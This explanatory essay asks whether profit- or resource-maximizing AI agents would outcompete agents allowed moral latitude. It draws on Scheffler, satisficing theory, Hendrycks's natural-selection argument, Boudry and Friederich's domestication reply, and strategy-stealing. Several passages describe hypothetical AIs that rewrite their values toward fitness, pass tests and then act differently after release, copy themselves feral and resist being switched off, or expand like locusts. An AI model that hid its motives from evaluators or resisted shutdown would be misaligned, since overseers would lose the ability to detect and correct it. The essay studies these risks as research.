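# Whether maximizing AI agents would outcompete agents that are permitted not to maximize

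## What maximizing, moral latitude and outcompeting mean

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with some independence, usually with a large language model at its core. It may trade, negotiate, write and run code, or direct other such systems. As companies give agents more of this work, agents compete with one another, and an old idea from economics and evolutionary theory comes up again. If one agent always takes the most it can get and another sometimes declines a gain, the second should fall behind, and after enough rounds most agents should be of the first kind. This process is usually called selection, in which some kinds of agent become more common because they survive, grow or leave more copies.

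Many moral theories let an agent do less than the best. Someone who has given a good part of her salary to charity may spend some of the rest on a piano, even though the money would do more good in a clinic abroad. Philosophers call this permission a moral option, or moral latitude. It lets the agent choose either the best available act or a worse one. A permissive agent accepts moral latitude and sometimes uses it. A maximizer always picks the act that scores highest on some quantity. Whether maximizing AI agents would outcompete permissive ones depends heavily on what that quantity is, what "outcompete" means, and what latitude allows.

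Developers can already give a model something like a moral outlook. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a small open model, Mistral 7B, on answers that a second model had rewritten to fit one of four outlooks: consequentialism (the right act is the one with the best outcome), deontology (some acts are wrong whatever their outcome), virtue ethics, and subordination to humans. The consequentialist copy then agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones, even when its safety examples all came from one narrow category such as harassment. They tested this by asking each model whether it would endorse a statement, which is weak evidence of how the model would act if it controlled a budget and faced a competitor.

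### Moral latitude as a rule

Samuel Scheffler defined moral latitude unusually precisely in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He started from Bernard Williams's objection to utilitarianism, the view that one must always produce the most total satisfaction. Williams objected that a utilitarian has to drop the projects around which she has built her life whenever doing so would produce more total satisfaction. Scheffler thought this slightly misidentified the problem, since nearly every moral view except egoism agrees that one's projects must give way if things get bad enough. He thought the problem was that consequentialism makes people give attention to what they care about in strict proportion to its value from an impersonal standpoint, and nobody comes to care about a child or a career in that way.

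His remedy is the agent-centred prerogative, a permission for each agent to count its own interests for more than the interests of others, up to some multiple M. Call the act that the agent prefers P. Take any alternative A that would have a better outcome overall. Let L be the net loss to other people if the agent does P instead of A, and let c be the net loss to the agent if it does A instead of P. Then the agent may do P as long as, for every such alternative,

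L ≤ M × c.

If M = 10 and preventing a loss to others would cost the agent 3, the agent may allow a loss of up to 30. It may allow a loss of 25, but it must bear the cost of 3 to prevent a loss of 40. An agent with M = 1, which gives its own costs no extra weight, would have to prevent any loss above 3.

An act must pass the test "for every such alternative". Suppose the agent can prevent a loss of 25 to others by giving up 3, or a loss of 15 by giving up 1. Doing nothing passes against the first option (25 is less than 30) but fails against the second (15 is more than 10), so the agent has to do at least the second. It may then stop, because going on to the first would mean giving up 2 more to spare others only 10 more, which is below the new limit of 20. The prerogative therefore lets an agent decline large sacrifices, but gives it very little room to withhold help that requires only a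 small one.

It also presupposes that something counts as a cost to the agent. If an AI agent has no interests or projects of its own, c is zero, M × c is zero, and the rule collapses into the demand always to do the best. Anyone who wants to extend Scheffler's kind of latitude to AI agents must therefore either credit them with projects or borrow the cost from the person or firm on whose behalf they act. (Those are quite different proposals. The second makes the agent's latitude only as wide as its owner's.)

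Scheffler offered no value for M and called the air of mathematical precision artificial. He also left open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, whatever the stakes. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) objects to his account and proposes a prerogative that drops the proportional relation between values, costs and reasons. Scheffler rejected a simpler design, a "protected zone" in which the agent must produce the best outcome half the time and may do anything in the other half. That would place no moral limits on the free half and would split the agent into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist. A fixed allowance of computing power for an AI agent to use as it likes would have much the same defect, unless other rules governed its use.

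Supererogation, an idea related to the prerogative, means going beyond the call of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the modern discussion to a 1958 article by J. O. Urmson, which described acts that are good to do but not bad to leave undone, such as throwing oneself on a grenade to save others. An agent acts supererogatorily if it could invoke the prerogative but does the best act anyway, even though its own projects suffer. Some philosophers deny that such acts exist. They argue that if an act is the best one available, the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it, so leaving it undone is wrong. On that view, no agent has moral latitude, and a permissive agent is just one that sometimes does wrong.

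The other idea is satisficing, or settling for good enough. Turri's *Satisficing* briefly defines it as a moral theory on which an act is right if it promotes a good enough outcome, which may fall short of the best. Giving five per cent of one's income to famine relief can then be right although giving fifty would be better. Unlike the prerogative, satisficing need not refer to any sacrifice by the agent, so a satisficer may stop at good enough even when doing better would require no sacrifice.

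Economists used the word "satisficing" before moral philosophers did, and in a weaker sense. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, begins with their example of a man who sells his house at a price he considers satisfactory and does not try for the highest price he could get. He would still accept a higher bid that was equally firm, but he doesn't look for one. Herbert Simon, whose work in economics Slote draws on, held that a firm with several options above its target will choose the best of those it knows about. Slote defends a stronger claim, which concerns a person's own good and not duties to others. An office worker who is neither hungry nor full may refuse a free snack that he knows he would enjoy. A fairy-tale character offered a single wish may ask for enough money to live comfortably, and stick to that when the wish-giver prompts him to ask for more. Slote argues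 that neither is irrational.

The difference between Simon's satisficer and Slote's matters a lot in a competition. Simon's loses whatever further searching would have found but saves the resources the search would have used, so its net loss may be small, or it may even come out ahead. Slote's turns down gains it could have had without giving anything up, and a rival can take them.

"Good enough" is ambiguous. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) distinguishes an absolute reading, on which the agent has to bring things up to a fixed level, from a comparative reading, on which it has to achieve a reasonable percentage of the best improvement open to it. When things are far below the fixed level and will stay there whatever the agent does, the absolute satisficer must do everything it can, as a maximizer would. Once things are above that level, it need do nothing, while the comparative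 satisficer must still achieve its percentage. Two AI agents told to do "enough" could therefore behave very differently, and the one with an absolute target would hold back most when things were going well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) lists several complaints against satisficing as a moral theory, including that it seems to permit an agent to prevent good gratuitously and that there is no obviously non-arbitrary way to set the level that counts as enough. The entry also suggests that satisficers might need moral prohibitions to protect them from maximizers. That point concerns the structure of a moral theory, but it applies with little change to markets and conflicts, where an agent that stops at good enough may be safe only if some rule restrains the agents around it.

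### Latitude and constraint

A rule of that protective kind is a constraint, a moral prohibition on a kind of act, such as lying or killing, that holds even when the act would bring about more good. The standard example is a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. Under consequentialism, the surgeon should kill the one, assuming no further effects, but a constraint against killing forbids it. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use the word for restrictions that may require one not to maximize the good. Latitude permits one not to maximize the good but never requires it.

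Latitude and constraints are independent of each other. Consequentialism has neither, while ordinary morality, as most people seem to hold it, has both. Scheffler's proposal, which he called a hybrid theory, has latitude without constraints, so one may always do what is best overall but sometimes need not. He noted in a footnote that a morality could also have constraints without latitude, and so always require the best act that the constraints allow.

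An AI trading agent might be permitted to pass up profits but never do so. Scheffler explicitly allows for a similar agent, one whose own project is to bring about the best outcome and which therefore does nothing that the prerogative forbids. The trading agent accepts moral latitude, but it is not a permissive agent because it never uses that latitude. Selection acts on what agents do, so if the trading agent makes the same trades as a maximizer every day, the market has no basis for favoring either one.

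Now consider an agent that competes flat out and will not lie. It undercuts every rival, works through the night and fights for the smallest contract, but it won't deceive a customer, even when the deception would win the sale and the profit would go to a good cause. This agent uses no latitude at all. It may still pay a price for its scruple, because there may be contracts that only a liar can win, and it cannot set the scruple aside when one of those comes up. (It may also win customers who value honesty. That is a question of fact about the market.)

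People who worry about competition tend to use a word like "restraint" for both constraints and latitude, and so misread the evidence. If honest sellers lose to fraudulent ones in some market, that shows that a constraint against fraud can be a disadvantage. It doesn't yet show that permission not to maximize is a disadvantage, because an agent with that permission could have started maximizing once the fraud appeared.

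Latitude alone does not make an agent gentle. Shelly Kagan argued against Scheffler in 1984 that the prerogative considers only the size of the loss to others, not whether the agent causes that loss or merely fails to prevent it. Most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But if M is large enough to excuse keeping the $10,000, it also excuses killing a rich uncle to inherit the same sum. In an essay added to the revised edition of his book, Scheffler replied that the example misleads in two ways, and that a hybrid theory may have its own grounds for prohibiting harm to others for the sake of outcomes that are less than the best. Even if he is right, that prohibition would be an addition to the prerogative. Without it, an agent with M = 10 could inflict a loss of 25 on a competitor to spare itself a loss of 3. Similarly, an AI agent whose favourite project was its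 own growth could grow at other people's expense, up to the limit M sets, in cases where an agent that counted everyone equally would have to stop.

### What a maximizer maximizes

We cannot tell how a maximizing agent will behave until we know what it maximizes. Scheffler points out that consequentialist theories all require agents to produce the highest-ranked outcome available, but they rank outcomes differently. Some rank them by total pleasure and some by the satisfaction of desires. Others take into account how evenly people share the good, and a few count the non-violation of rights as part of the good.

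One can stretch "maximizing" until it means nothing. Another encyclopedia article titled *Deontological Ethics* notes that if "the best alternative" may rest on any consideration, the contrast between consequentialism and its rivals blurs. Slote faces a similar reply about the snack. Perhaps the man who refuses it doesn't regard it as a good thing in the circumstances, and so has chosen what is best for himself. If that reply is always available, everyone maximizes something, and "maximizers win" only means that whoever won was maximizing something. The claim has content only if one specifies beforehand what is being maximized.

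Two kinds of maximizer matter most for AI agents. An impartial maximizer always does what produces the most good overall, counting everyone equally. A resource maximizer always does what most increases its own money, computing power or influence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described something close to a resource maximizer in a 2025 talk about "locust-like" value systems, which maximize growth and power for their own sake. He argued that deeply good values might be inherently uncompetitive against them, even if engineers had solved the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

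| Agent | What it does with a surplus | What it will not do |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial maximizer | Puts every unit where it does the most good for everyone, now or later | Keep a unit that would do more good elsewhere. It will lie or break a promise if that brings more good |
| Resource maximizer | Reinvests in whatever adds most to its own money, computing power or influence | Give a unit away without expecting a larger return |
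| Permissive agent | Gives, keeps, invests or leaves it idle, as it chooses, within the limits of its latitude | Withhold help when the loss to others is more than M times its own cost. Any other refusal comes from a constraint, if it has one |

Suppose the impartial maximizer and the permissive agent each have a surplus of 100, and a relief fund turns each unit into three units' worth of good for other people. The impartial maximizer gives all 100, unless it expects to do more good by investing the money and giving later. The permissive agent with M = 10 may keep everything, because giving would cost it 100 and the 300 of good to others is less than ten times that. If the maximizer gives and the permissive agent keeps its surplus, the permissive agent is richer next year. So on a plain reading, the claim that maximizers outcompete permissive agents may be false of the impartial maximizer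 and true of the resource maximizer, and showing it for one doesn't establish it for the other.

The impartial maximizer can partly catch up. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian whom Scheffler quotes, observed that each person is better placed to look after her own happiness than other people's, so impartial reasoning often recommends attention to oneself. For the same reason, an impartial AI agent might spend years building up its resources, and it would look just like a resource maximizer until the time came to spend them. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing" is a general version of this idea, in which an agent copies whatever a rival does to gain influence and later uses that influence for its own ends.

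### Three senses of outcompeting

"Outcompete" can mean that the losing kind of agent dies out, that it holds a smaller share of all resources, or that it ends up with less than it had. Writers on the subject easily switch between these meanings, and an argument for one outcome often doesn't support the others.

An agent's share of resources can shrink while its holdings grow. In a simple example, two agents start with 100 units each. The permissive agent spends part of its returns on its own projects and grows at 3 per cent a year, while a resource maximizer reinvests everything and grows at 5 per cent. After fifty years the permissive agent has about 438 units and the maximizer about 1,147. The permissive agent's share has fallen from a half to about 28 per cent, but it is more than four times as rich as when it began. After two hundred years its share is about 2 per cent and its holdings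 are around 36,900 units. As long as the gap in growth rates lasts, its share keeps falling towards zero, but its holdings keep growing and it never dies out.

That picture assumes that total resources can keep growing. If the two agents are dividing a fixed stock of land, energy or customers, an agent whose share shrinks also has less in absolute terms. If it has running costs, such as a monthly bill for servers, it can then fall below the level it needs to keep operating. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, considers the extreme case, in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organization but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. A falling share leads to an outcome like that only under further assumptions about scarcity or about what the winners do with their advantage.

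When an agent's resources grow but its share of the total falls, whether that matters depends on what the agent wants resources for. It matters if the agent wants power, which depends on how much others have. In an auction for scarce chips, the richest bidder wins, however much the others have gained since last year. The same is true of shareholder votes, lobbying and, most of all, armed conflict, where an agent with 2 per cent of the world's resources keeps what it has only if defending is much easier than attacking or if somebody else protects it. One commenter under the transcript of Carlsmith's talk offered a personal guess that letting locust-like values run free would lose perhaps a fifth of the expected value of the future, and added that serious countermeasures would be necessary wherever defenders lacked a sufficient advantage in space combat. Whether defenders would have that advantage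 is the right question to ask.

If property is secure and the agent's aims need only a certain amount, its share hardly matters. If running one clinic takes 100 units, an agent with 438 can run four, and its patients are no worse off because another agent is far richer, as long as the richer agent hasn't driven up the price of doctors. Similarly, Slote's wisher asked only for enough to be comfortable. If his neighbour wishes for a mountain of gold, he still has everything he wanted, unless the neighbour uses the gold to buy the village.

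The original question breaks up into three smaller ones. The first is whether latitude puts an agent at a disadvantage. A permission has no effect until the agent uses it, and some uses lose little or are even profitable, like the house seller's quick sale, while others lower the growth rate year after year. The second is whether the agent can suspend its latitude. Latitude always includes permission to do the best act, so a permissive agent under pressure could in principle maximize until the pressure lifted, provided that it noticed in time and that full effort was enough. An agent under a constraint does not have this option. The third is whether latitude would last. An agent that has to suspend its latitude in every quarter in which a rival is gaining may never get to use it, and its owner might reasonably question whether the next version should have it.

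## The argument that selection favours the maximizer

The simplest reason to expect maximizing AI agents to outcompete permissive ones, which are allowed not to maximize, is evolutionary. Given four premises, permissive agents could become steadily rarer even if nobody set out to remove them and no maximizer attacked them.

1. AI agents differ in how often they use their latitude, and new agents tend to resemble the older ones on which developers base them.
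2. An agent that uses its latitude ends up with fewer resources than it would have had by maximizing.
3. Agents with more resources survive longer, make more copies of themselves or win more deployments.
4. Nothing outside the competition cancels that advantage.

The premise that latitude reduces an agent's resources has exceptions, such as the house seller's quick sale, but the argument only requires it to be true on average. If it is, permissive agents make up a shrinking share of the population.

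*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gives the fullest version of this argument for AI. Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others. An agent can be selfish in this sense without malice or intention. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The paper does not discuss moral latitude.

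### Why selection might apply to AI agents

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin put forward for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The conditions don't require genes, so web browsers and car designs can meet them too. Hendrycks expects AI agents to vary because armies, companies and private users will want different things from them. He expects resemblance because developers adapt old models, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses the architecture, data and training environments of successful predecessors. He expects some agents to spread faster than others because buyers adopt AIs that are useful or merely appear useful, and because an AI that has become awkward to switch off will tend to stay on.

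Hendrycks argues that once these conditions hold, only the strength of selection is uncertain. Selection is stronger when agents vary more, compete harder and adapt faster. An AI generation might take minutes, so a population of AIs could go through millions of generations in one human lifetime.

Hendrycks makes two distinct arguments that bear on restraint. The first concerns what agents refuse to do. He imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it does better when lawbreaking is profitable and nobody notices. Hendrycks expects it to outperform the first because it has more options. This argument gives a reason to think constraints are a handicap, but it doesn't extend to moral latitude, because latitude removes no options.

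Hendrycks's other argument does apply to agents that are permitted not to maximize, because they use that latitude to pursue things other than their own spread. He supposes that some AIs will be able to rewrite their own code and so change their values. Some of them might then come to value fitness, the rate at which they spread, above everything else. An AI that also valued beauty, pleasure or its relationships would use some of its resources on those and fall behind the AIs that didn't. He calls this process fitness convergence and the winners fitness maximizers.

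*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), however, traces human values to Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until they press against the limits of their resources. If that is right, competition does not always eliminate every value except the wish to spread, since people also care about friendship and music. Hendrycks could answer that no human ancestor was able to rewrite its own motives, and that an AI with this power would have less use for motives that serve fitness only indirectly. Whether it would gain from rewriting them depends on how well it can work out what helps it spread, which is an empirical question he doesn't settle.

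### Cooperation between unequal partners

Helping is also common in nature. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed. Hendrycks thinks the main mechanisms behind such behaviour would fail to make AIs considerate towards people.

Under reciprocity, an individual helps another because it expects the other to return the favour, or because a good reputation will bring help from third parties. This gives AIs a reason to help people only while people have something to offer. Once AIs are far more capable than us, Hendrycks expects them to gain little from trading favours with us, much as people seldom cooperate with ravens.

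Kin selection can spread a gene for helping relatives because relatives tend to carry the same gene. The standard condition is Hamilton's rule, r × b > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion needs only that r between humans and AIs is close to zero. He points out that a person is far more closely related to a cow than to an AI, and that we would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

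Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate. A mixed group of people and AIs would lose to all-AI groups unless the people contributed something. Groups that cooperate internally can also be brutal to outsiders, as chimpanzee groups can be.

Hendrycks also doubts that more intelligent AIs would reason their way to kindness. Moral reasoning would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs act on them. A Kantian AI that refused to lie or kill might still not care whether people live well.

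All of this concerns how AIs would treat people. Maximizing and permissive AI agents would compete with each other, and Hendrycks thinks reciprocity and kinship could well develop among AIs. A permissive agent that gives up a gain to another AI may therefore be repaid, depending on how they bargain, but one that leaves part of a market to human firms probably won't be once those firms have nothing it needs. So, on his argument, permissive behaviour is least likely to survive competition where people would benefit from it.

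### What a one-point difference in growth does

Suppose that permissive agents and resource maximizers begin with equal resources. The maximizers grow by 10 per cent a year. The permissive agents spend a little on other things and grow by 9 per cent. After t years the permissive share of the total is

1 / (1 + (1.10/1.09)^t).

| Years | Permissive share | Permissive holdings (start = 1) | Maximizers' holdings (start = 1) |
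|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 39% | 74 | 117 |
| 100 | 29% | about 5,500 | about 13,800 |
| 250 | 9% | about 2.3 billion | about 22 billion |
| 500 | 1% | about 5 × 10^18 | about 5 × 10^20 |

As in the earlier example of growth at 3 and 5 per cent, the permissive agents' share falls towards zero even though their holdings grow. A head start only delays the fall. If permissive agents began with 99 per cent of everything, their share would still fall to about half after 500 years and to 1 per cent after 1,000.

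The last row of the table also has holdings growing by a factor of 10^18, which is impossible, so growth would have to slow long before year 500. If total resources are fixed and the maximizers keep the same relative advantage in every round, the shares in the table stay the same but the permissive group's holdings shrink. If the two groups start with 100 units each, the permissive group would have 57 units after 100 rounds and 2 after 500.

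A round could be shorter than a year. If agents competed for deployments every day, 500 rounds would take less than a year and a half, which is why Hendrycks emphasizes the number of generations. But the maximizers must gain some share in each round. Faster copying doesn't change the shares if both kinds of agent copy themselves equally fast.

The outcome also depends heavily on how the permissive agents use their freedom not to maximize. If they use it in only one year out of ten and grow at 10 per cent in the others, their share is still 48 per cent after a century and 39 per cent after five centuries, because they have grown more slowly in only 10 or 50 of those years. If they spend a fixed sum each year, their share never goes to zero. An agent that starts with 100 units, grows at 10 per cent and spends 1 unit a year has 109 units after the first year, the same as an agent that grows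 at 9 per cent. But as it gets richer, that 1 unit becomes a smaller fraction of its wealth, and its share settles at about 47 per cent.

An agent that stops growing once it has enough does far worse. If it stopped after passing 1,000 units in year 25, its share would be less than 0.1 per cent after a century, though it might have everything it wanted. Permissive agents' shares shrink towards zero only if what they give up by not maximizing grows as fast as their wealth.

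The table assumes, finally, that no agent changes from one kind to the other. George Price's equation, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for describing how traits evolve, covers the general case:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

Here, each unit of resources scores 1 if a permissive agent holds it and 0 if a maximizer does. The average score z̄ is then the permissive share, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one year. The growth factor w is 1.09 or 1.10, w̄ is its average, and E means "the average of". The covariance term measures the effect of competition, which lowers the permissive share by 0.23 percentage points in the first year. The other term measures the effect of anything that changes the agents themselves from one year to the next, such as retraining.

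If developers turn 1 in 200 maximizers into permissive agents each year, the permissive share gains 0.25 points from this in the first year, slightly more than it loses to competition, and it rises until it settles at 55 per cent. So a weak influence from outside the competition can offset a one-point gap in growth. If permissive agents didn't grow while maximizers grew at 10 per cent, developers would have to convert 1 in 20 maximizers every year for the share to settle at the same 55 per cent. If developers instead turned permissive agents into maximizers, the permissive share would fall faster than the table shows.

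### Breeding in place of blind selection

The people who build and buy AI agents could supply that outside force. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that Hendrycks has shown it will produce selfish agents. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, since dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But breeders have mostly wanted friendly, obedient dogs and have killed, or refused to breed from, those that attacked people, so selection has favoured docility. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using Lewontin's undemanding conditions to show that selection applies to AI, and then relying on blind selection to predict what it will produce.

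They call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction and feral when it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. By this test, they classed the AI systems of their day as domesticated, because people decided which models to build, release or withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not come about through GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

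Their objection also weakens the premise that new agents resemble the older ones. In the clearest cases of natural selection, individuals inherit only from their parents, so a successful family stays distinct from its rivals. AI developers borrow from competitors, build on openly published models and sometimes replace a design entirely. As lineages mix, selection has less effect. A firm could copy a maximizer's forecasting method for its own permissive agent without copying the drive to maximize, which would narrow the gap in growth rates.

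A firm that cannot tell why a rival's agent succeeds may copy all of it, including its greed. Boudry and Friederich compare opaque AI systems to crops before modern genetics, when breeders did not understand how inheritance worked and sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes. In any case, Hendrycks's argument requires only some resemblance from one generation to the next, so selection still works when traits are inherited together, though more slowly.

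Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding, and argues in an appendix that people who select AIs are rarely free to choose the traits they want. A company that has to match its rivals picks the agent that keeps it competitive, so competitive pressure determines its choice. He cites the history of AI as evidence that developers give up control for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The learned systems that replaced such programs perform better, but even their makers don't fully understand them.

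In his starkest example, decision-makers in a war believe that they will certainly lose unless they give their AIs more autonomy, and that doing so carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them. They may rationally take the risk. A dog breeder faces no such pressure and can keep a gentle, unprofitable dog for as long as she can afford to feed it.

Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights and regulators insist on them. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to early predictions that competition between operators would weaken its safety standards. The comparison is weak in one respect, because airline passengers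 are protecting themselves when they demand safety, whereas someone who buys an AI agent that bargains ruthlessly collects the gains while other people bear the losses. The buyer's own preferences therefore do much less to restrain the agent. Regulation might do more, though Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor and so far more ways to go wrong.

Boudry (2025) extends this reply to rival states in an essay for general readers that shares the paper's title. He argues that even Russia or China would be badly served by AIs that pursued their own ends and might turn on their makers. That seems right, but it concerns loyalty. A government may well want a loyal AI that takes every advantage on its behalf, and a company may want one that pursues every available profit. Such an agent would be docile towards its owner but would still maximize in its dealings with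 everyone else.

Boudry and Friederich recognise something close to this when they warn that domesticated does not mean safe. An army could select its AI weapons for lethality and still have full control over their reproduction. So domestication protects latitude only if the breeders value it. If they value profit, they will breed for whatever they believe increases it. (Whether firms that maximize profit really do survive better is a separate question about markets.)

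Breeders also have trouble selecting against traits they can't see. Hendrycks notes that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because many aggressive people behave well when they expect to be caught. An AI that understood its situation might likewise pass its tests and act differently after release. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. They add that selection could build up hidden selfishness only if developers failed to notice and respond over many generations. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but a weaker one if some agents come to seek power in another way, such as through a flaw in training, because tests that miss the trait would let it spread.

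Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would become feral if they copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied and competed for computing power and money, selection could well produce agents that seek dominance and resist any attempt to switch them off. As an illustration, they cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled "Robotic Park" where robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use its 3-D printers to make their successors. Boudry writes that reading Hendrycks made him take such scenarios more seriously, although in early 2025 he saw no sign that anyone was heading towards one.

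Boudry and Friederich then limit this concession by suggesting that highly intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution, so even their unsupervised development would not be blind. But if a hundred lineages of AIs each designed their successors with great care, without coordinating, the one that designed its successors to expand fastest would still end up with the most resources. Boudry and Friederich grant that competition between companies can likewise lead to results that none of them intended. Hendrycks's fitness maximizers have plenty of foresight, and they use it to spread faster. Foresight would protect AIs' latitude not to maximize only if the planners could also hold one another to a shared plan.

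### Which maximizer the argument favours

Selection favours the kinds of agent that spread fastest, but most conceivable maximizers maximize something other than their own spread. Hendrycks thinks an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, a stock example from earlier writing on AI risk, would be unfit in a world with many competing AIs because its obsession is so senseless. Even greed for power can reduce fitness. An agent that hoards everything for itself may lose to one that gives up some of its power to create varied offspring, which can help one another and do not all share the same weakness.

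The impartial maximizer fares badly for a simpler reason, which is that it has a duty to give its surplus away. Suppose it earns 10 per cent a year and gives half of that to a relief fund, so that its resources grow by 5 per cent. If permissive agents start with equal resources and grow by 9 per cent a year, the maximizer holds about 2 per cent of the joint total after a century. All four premises can hold in this case with the roles reversed, so that the permissive agents spread because they keep something for themselves.

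An impartial maximizer might not last the century, because most AI agents work with somebody else's money. Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children while they sleep, the guard does the work, and the parents' care for the children directs it. An AI agent that directed its work by its own impartial values might send its employer's profits to a malaria charity, and the employer would replace it. If it served the employer's values instead, it might keep its job, but it would no longer be an impartial maximizer at work.

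An impartial maximizer that owned its resources could postpone its giving and, by strategy-stealing, grow as fast as a resource maximizer while it waited. But it has to spend eventually to do any good, and then it falls behind any rival that keeps reinvesting. That matters if the rival can still take something from it. Carlsmith also describes locust-like agents whose strategy it could not copy even while it waited. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something, whether happy people or paperclips, would destroy what it was competing for if it did the same. As Carlsmith admits, nobody knows whether waste on that scale would bring any such advantage.

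## Whether an agent free to hold back can still compete in full

The selection argument assumes that a permissive agent keeps growing slightly more slowly than its rivals. But an agent that is permitted not to maximize is also permitted to maximize, so it may stop holding back when it starts to lose ground. A shopkeeper who closes on Sundays because she likes the day off can start opening on Sundays the same week a competitor does. If permissive agents can always do this, the difference in growth rates that the selection argument depends on need never arise.

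### Copying the rival's strategy

Christiano calls this kind of reply strategy-stealing, a term from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and follow that strategy from then on. If the strategy later called for the square of the opening move, the first player could move anywhere else. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof doesn't require knowing what the strategy would be.

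Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies the idea to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from people's, could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if they can decide later what to use it for.

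A permissive agent has every option open to a resource maximizer with equal resources and equal skill. Money, computing power and land are useful for almost any purpose, so the best ways to gather them are much the same whatever each agent wants them for. The permissive agent can therefore copy the maximizer and expect to hold as much at the end of the competition. The two act differently only after that, when the permissive agent spends its half on things like clinics and pianos and the maximizer keeps reinvesting.

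Scheffler's prerogative lets an agent do anything an impartial maximizer would do, and more, but not everything a resource maximizer would do. With M = 10, an agent may not make a move that gains it 3 and harms others by 40, unless that move is also the best act overall, for instance because the rival would do far more damage with the influence. A resource maximizer would make the move anyway. This limit on matching a resource maximizer matters most in contests that agents win by hurting others.

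In the comments under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objected that "assumption" is the wrong word, because people who rely on the idea are proposing to make it true. He also thought that he and Christiano had both been switching between two claims, one about capturing as much influence as a rival and one about getting a good outcome from that influence. Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption to be granted for the sake of argument, and he agreed that the research goal deserved a better name. Whether a particular agent can copy a particular rival remains an open question in each case.

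### Competing first and spending later

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, worked through a version of this argument in 2012, using the example of two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with people living rich and happy lives. The other, which Shulman called the Locusts, wants only to expand as fast as possible. One might expect the Locusts to take nearly everything.

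Shulman argued that Locusts, which only expand, would be almost exactly as competitive as rivals that plan to make good lives once the expansion is over. The fastest way to expand is probably to send out probes that build copies of themselves at each new star. These probes must carry an enormous store of astronomical and technical information anyway, and an instruction to make good lives later might add one part in a billion to it. Since the store is a small part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow the journey by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, their rivals would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and chance differences such as meteorite impacts would matter far more.

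These ratios are Shulman's guesses, but the argument doesn't depend much on their exact size. It depends on the difference between having a purpose and spending resources on it. The permissive agents in the earlier table grew at 9 per cent while maximizers grew at 10, because they spent resources on their purposes every year. Shulman's civilisation spends almost nothing on its purposes until the race is over, so it loses almost no growth during the race.

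The race also ends, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable. A tiny handicap therefore has limited time to build up, though over a trillion trillion light years it would be overwhelming. As the last reachable galaxies fill up, burning resources for extra speed wins less and less new territory, so the patient civilisation can cut back well before it stops expanding.

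The economist Robin Hanson agreed with Shulman, provided the agents were patient, and added that patience takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. His reply seems fair for an agent whose designers get its goals right. But some goals can't wait, however patient the agent is. A clinic that opens in fifty years won't help people who are ill now, so an agent that cares about them has to spend now to help them.

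An agent can give up resources once without being driven out of the competition. In a passage that Wei Dai quotes, Christiano concedes that actors who care less about the long term will have less influence over it, which may give unaligned AI systems a one-time advantage but does not change the basic dynamics. If one of two equal rivals gives away half its wealth and then competes in full, it will keep a steady third of the total. Wei Dai found Christiano's argument too glib, since a single loss of that kind could still forfeit much of the future's potential value. Both can be right, because the loss is bounded but may still be large.

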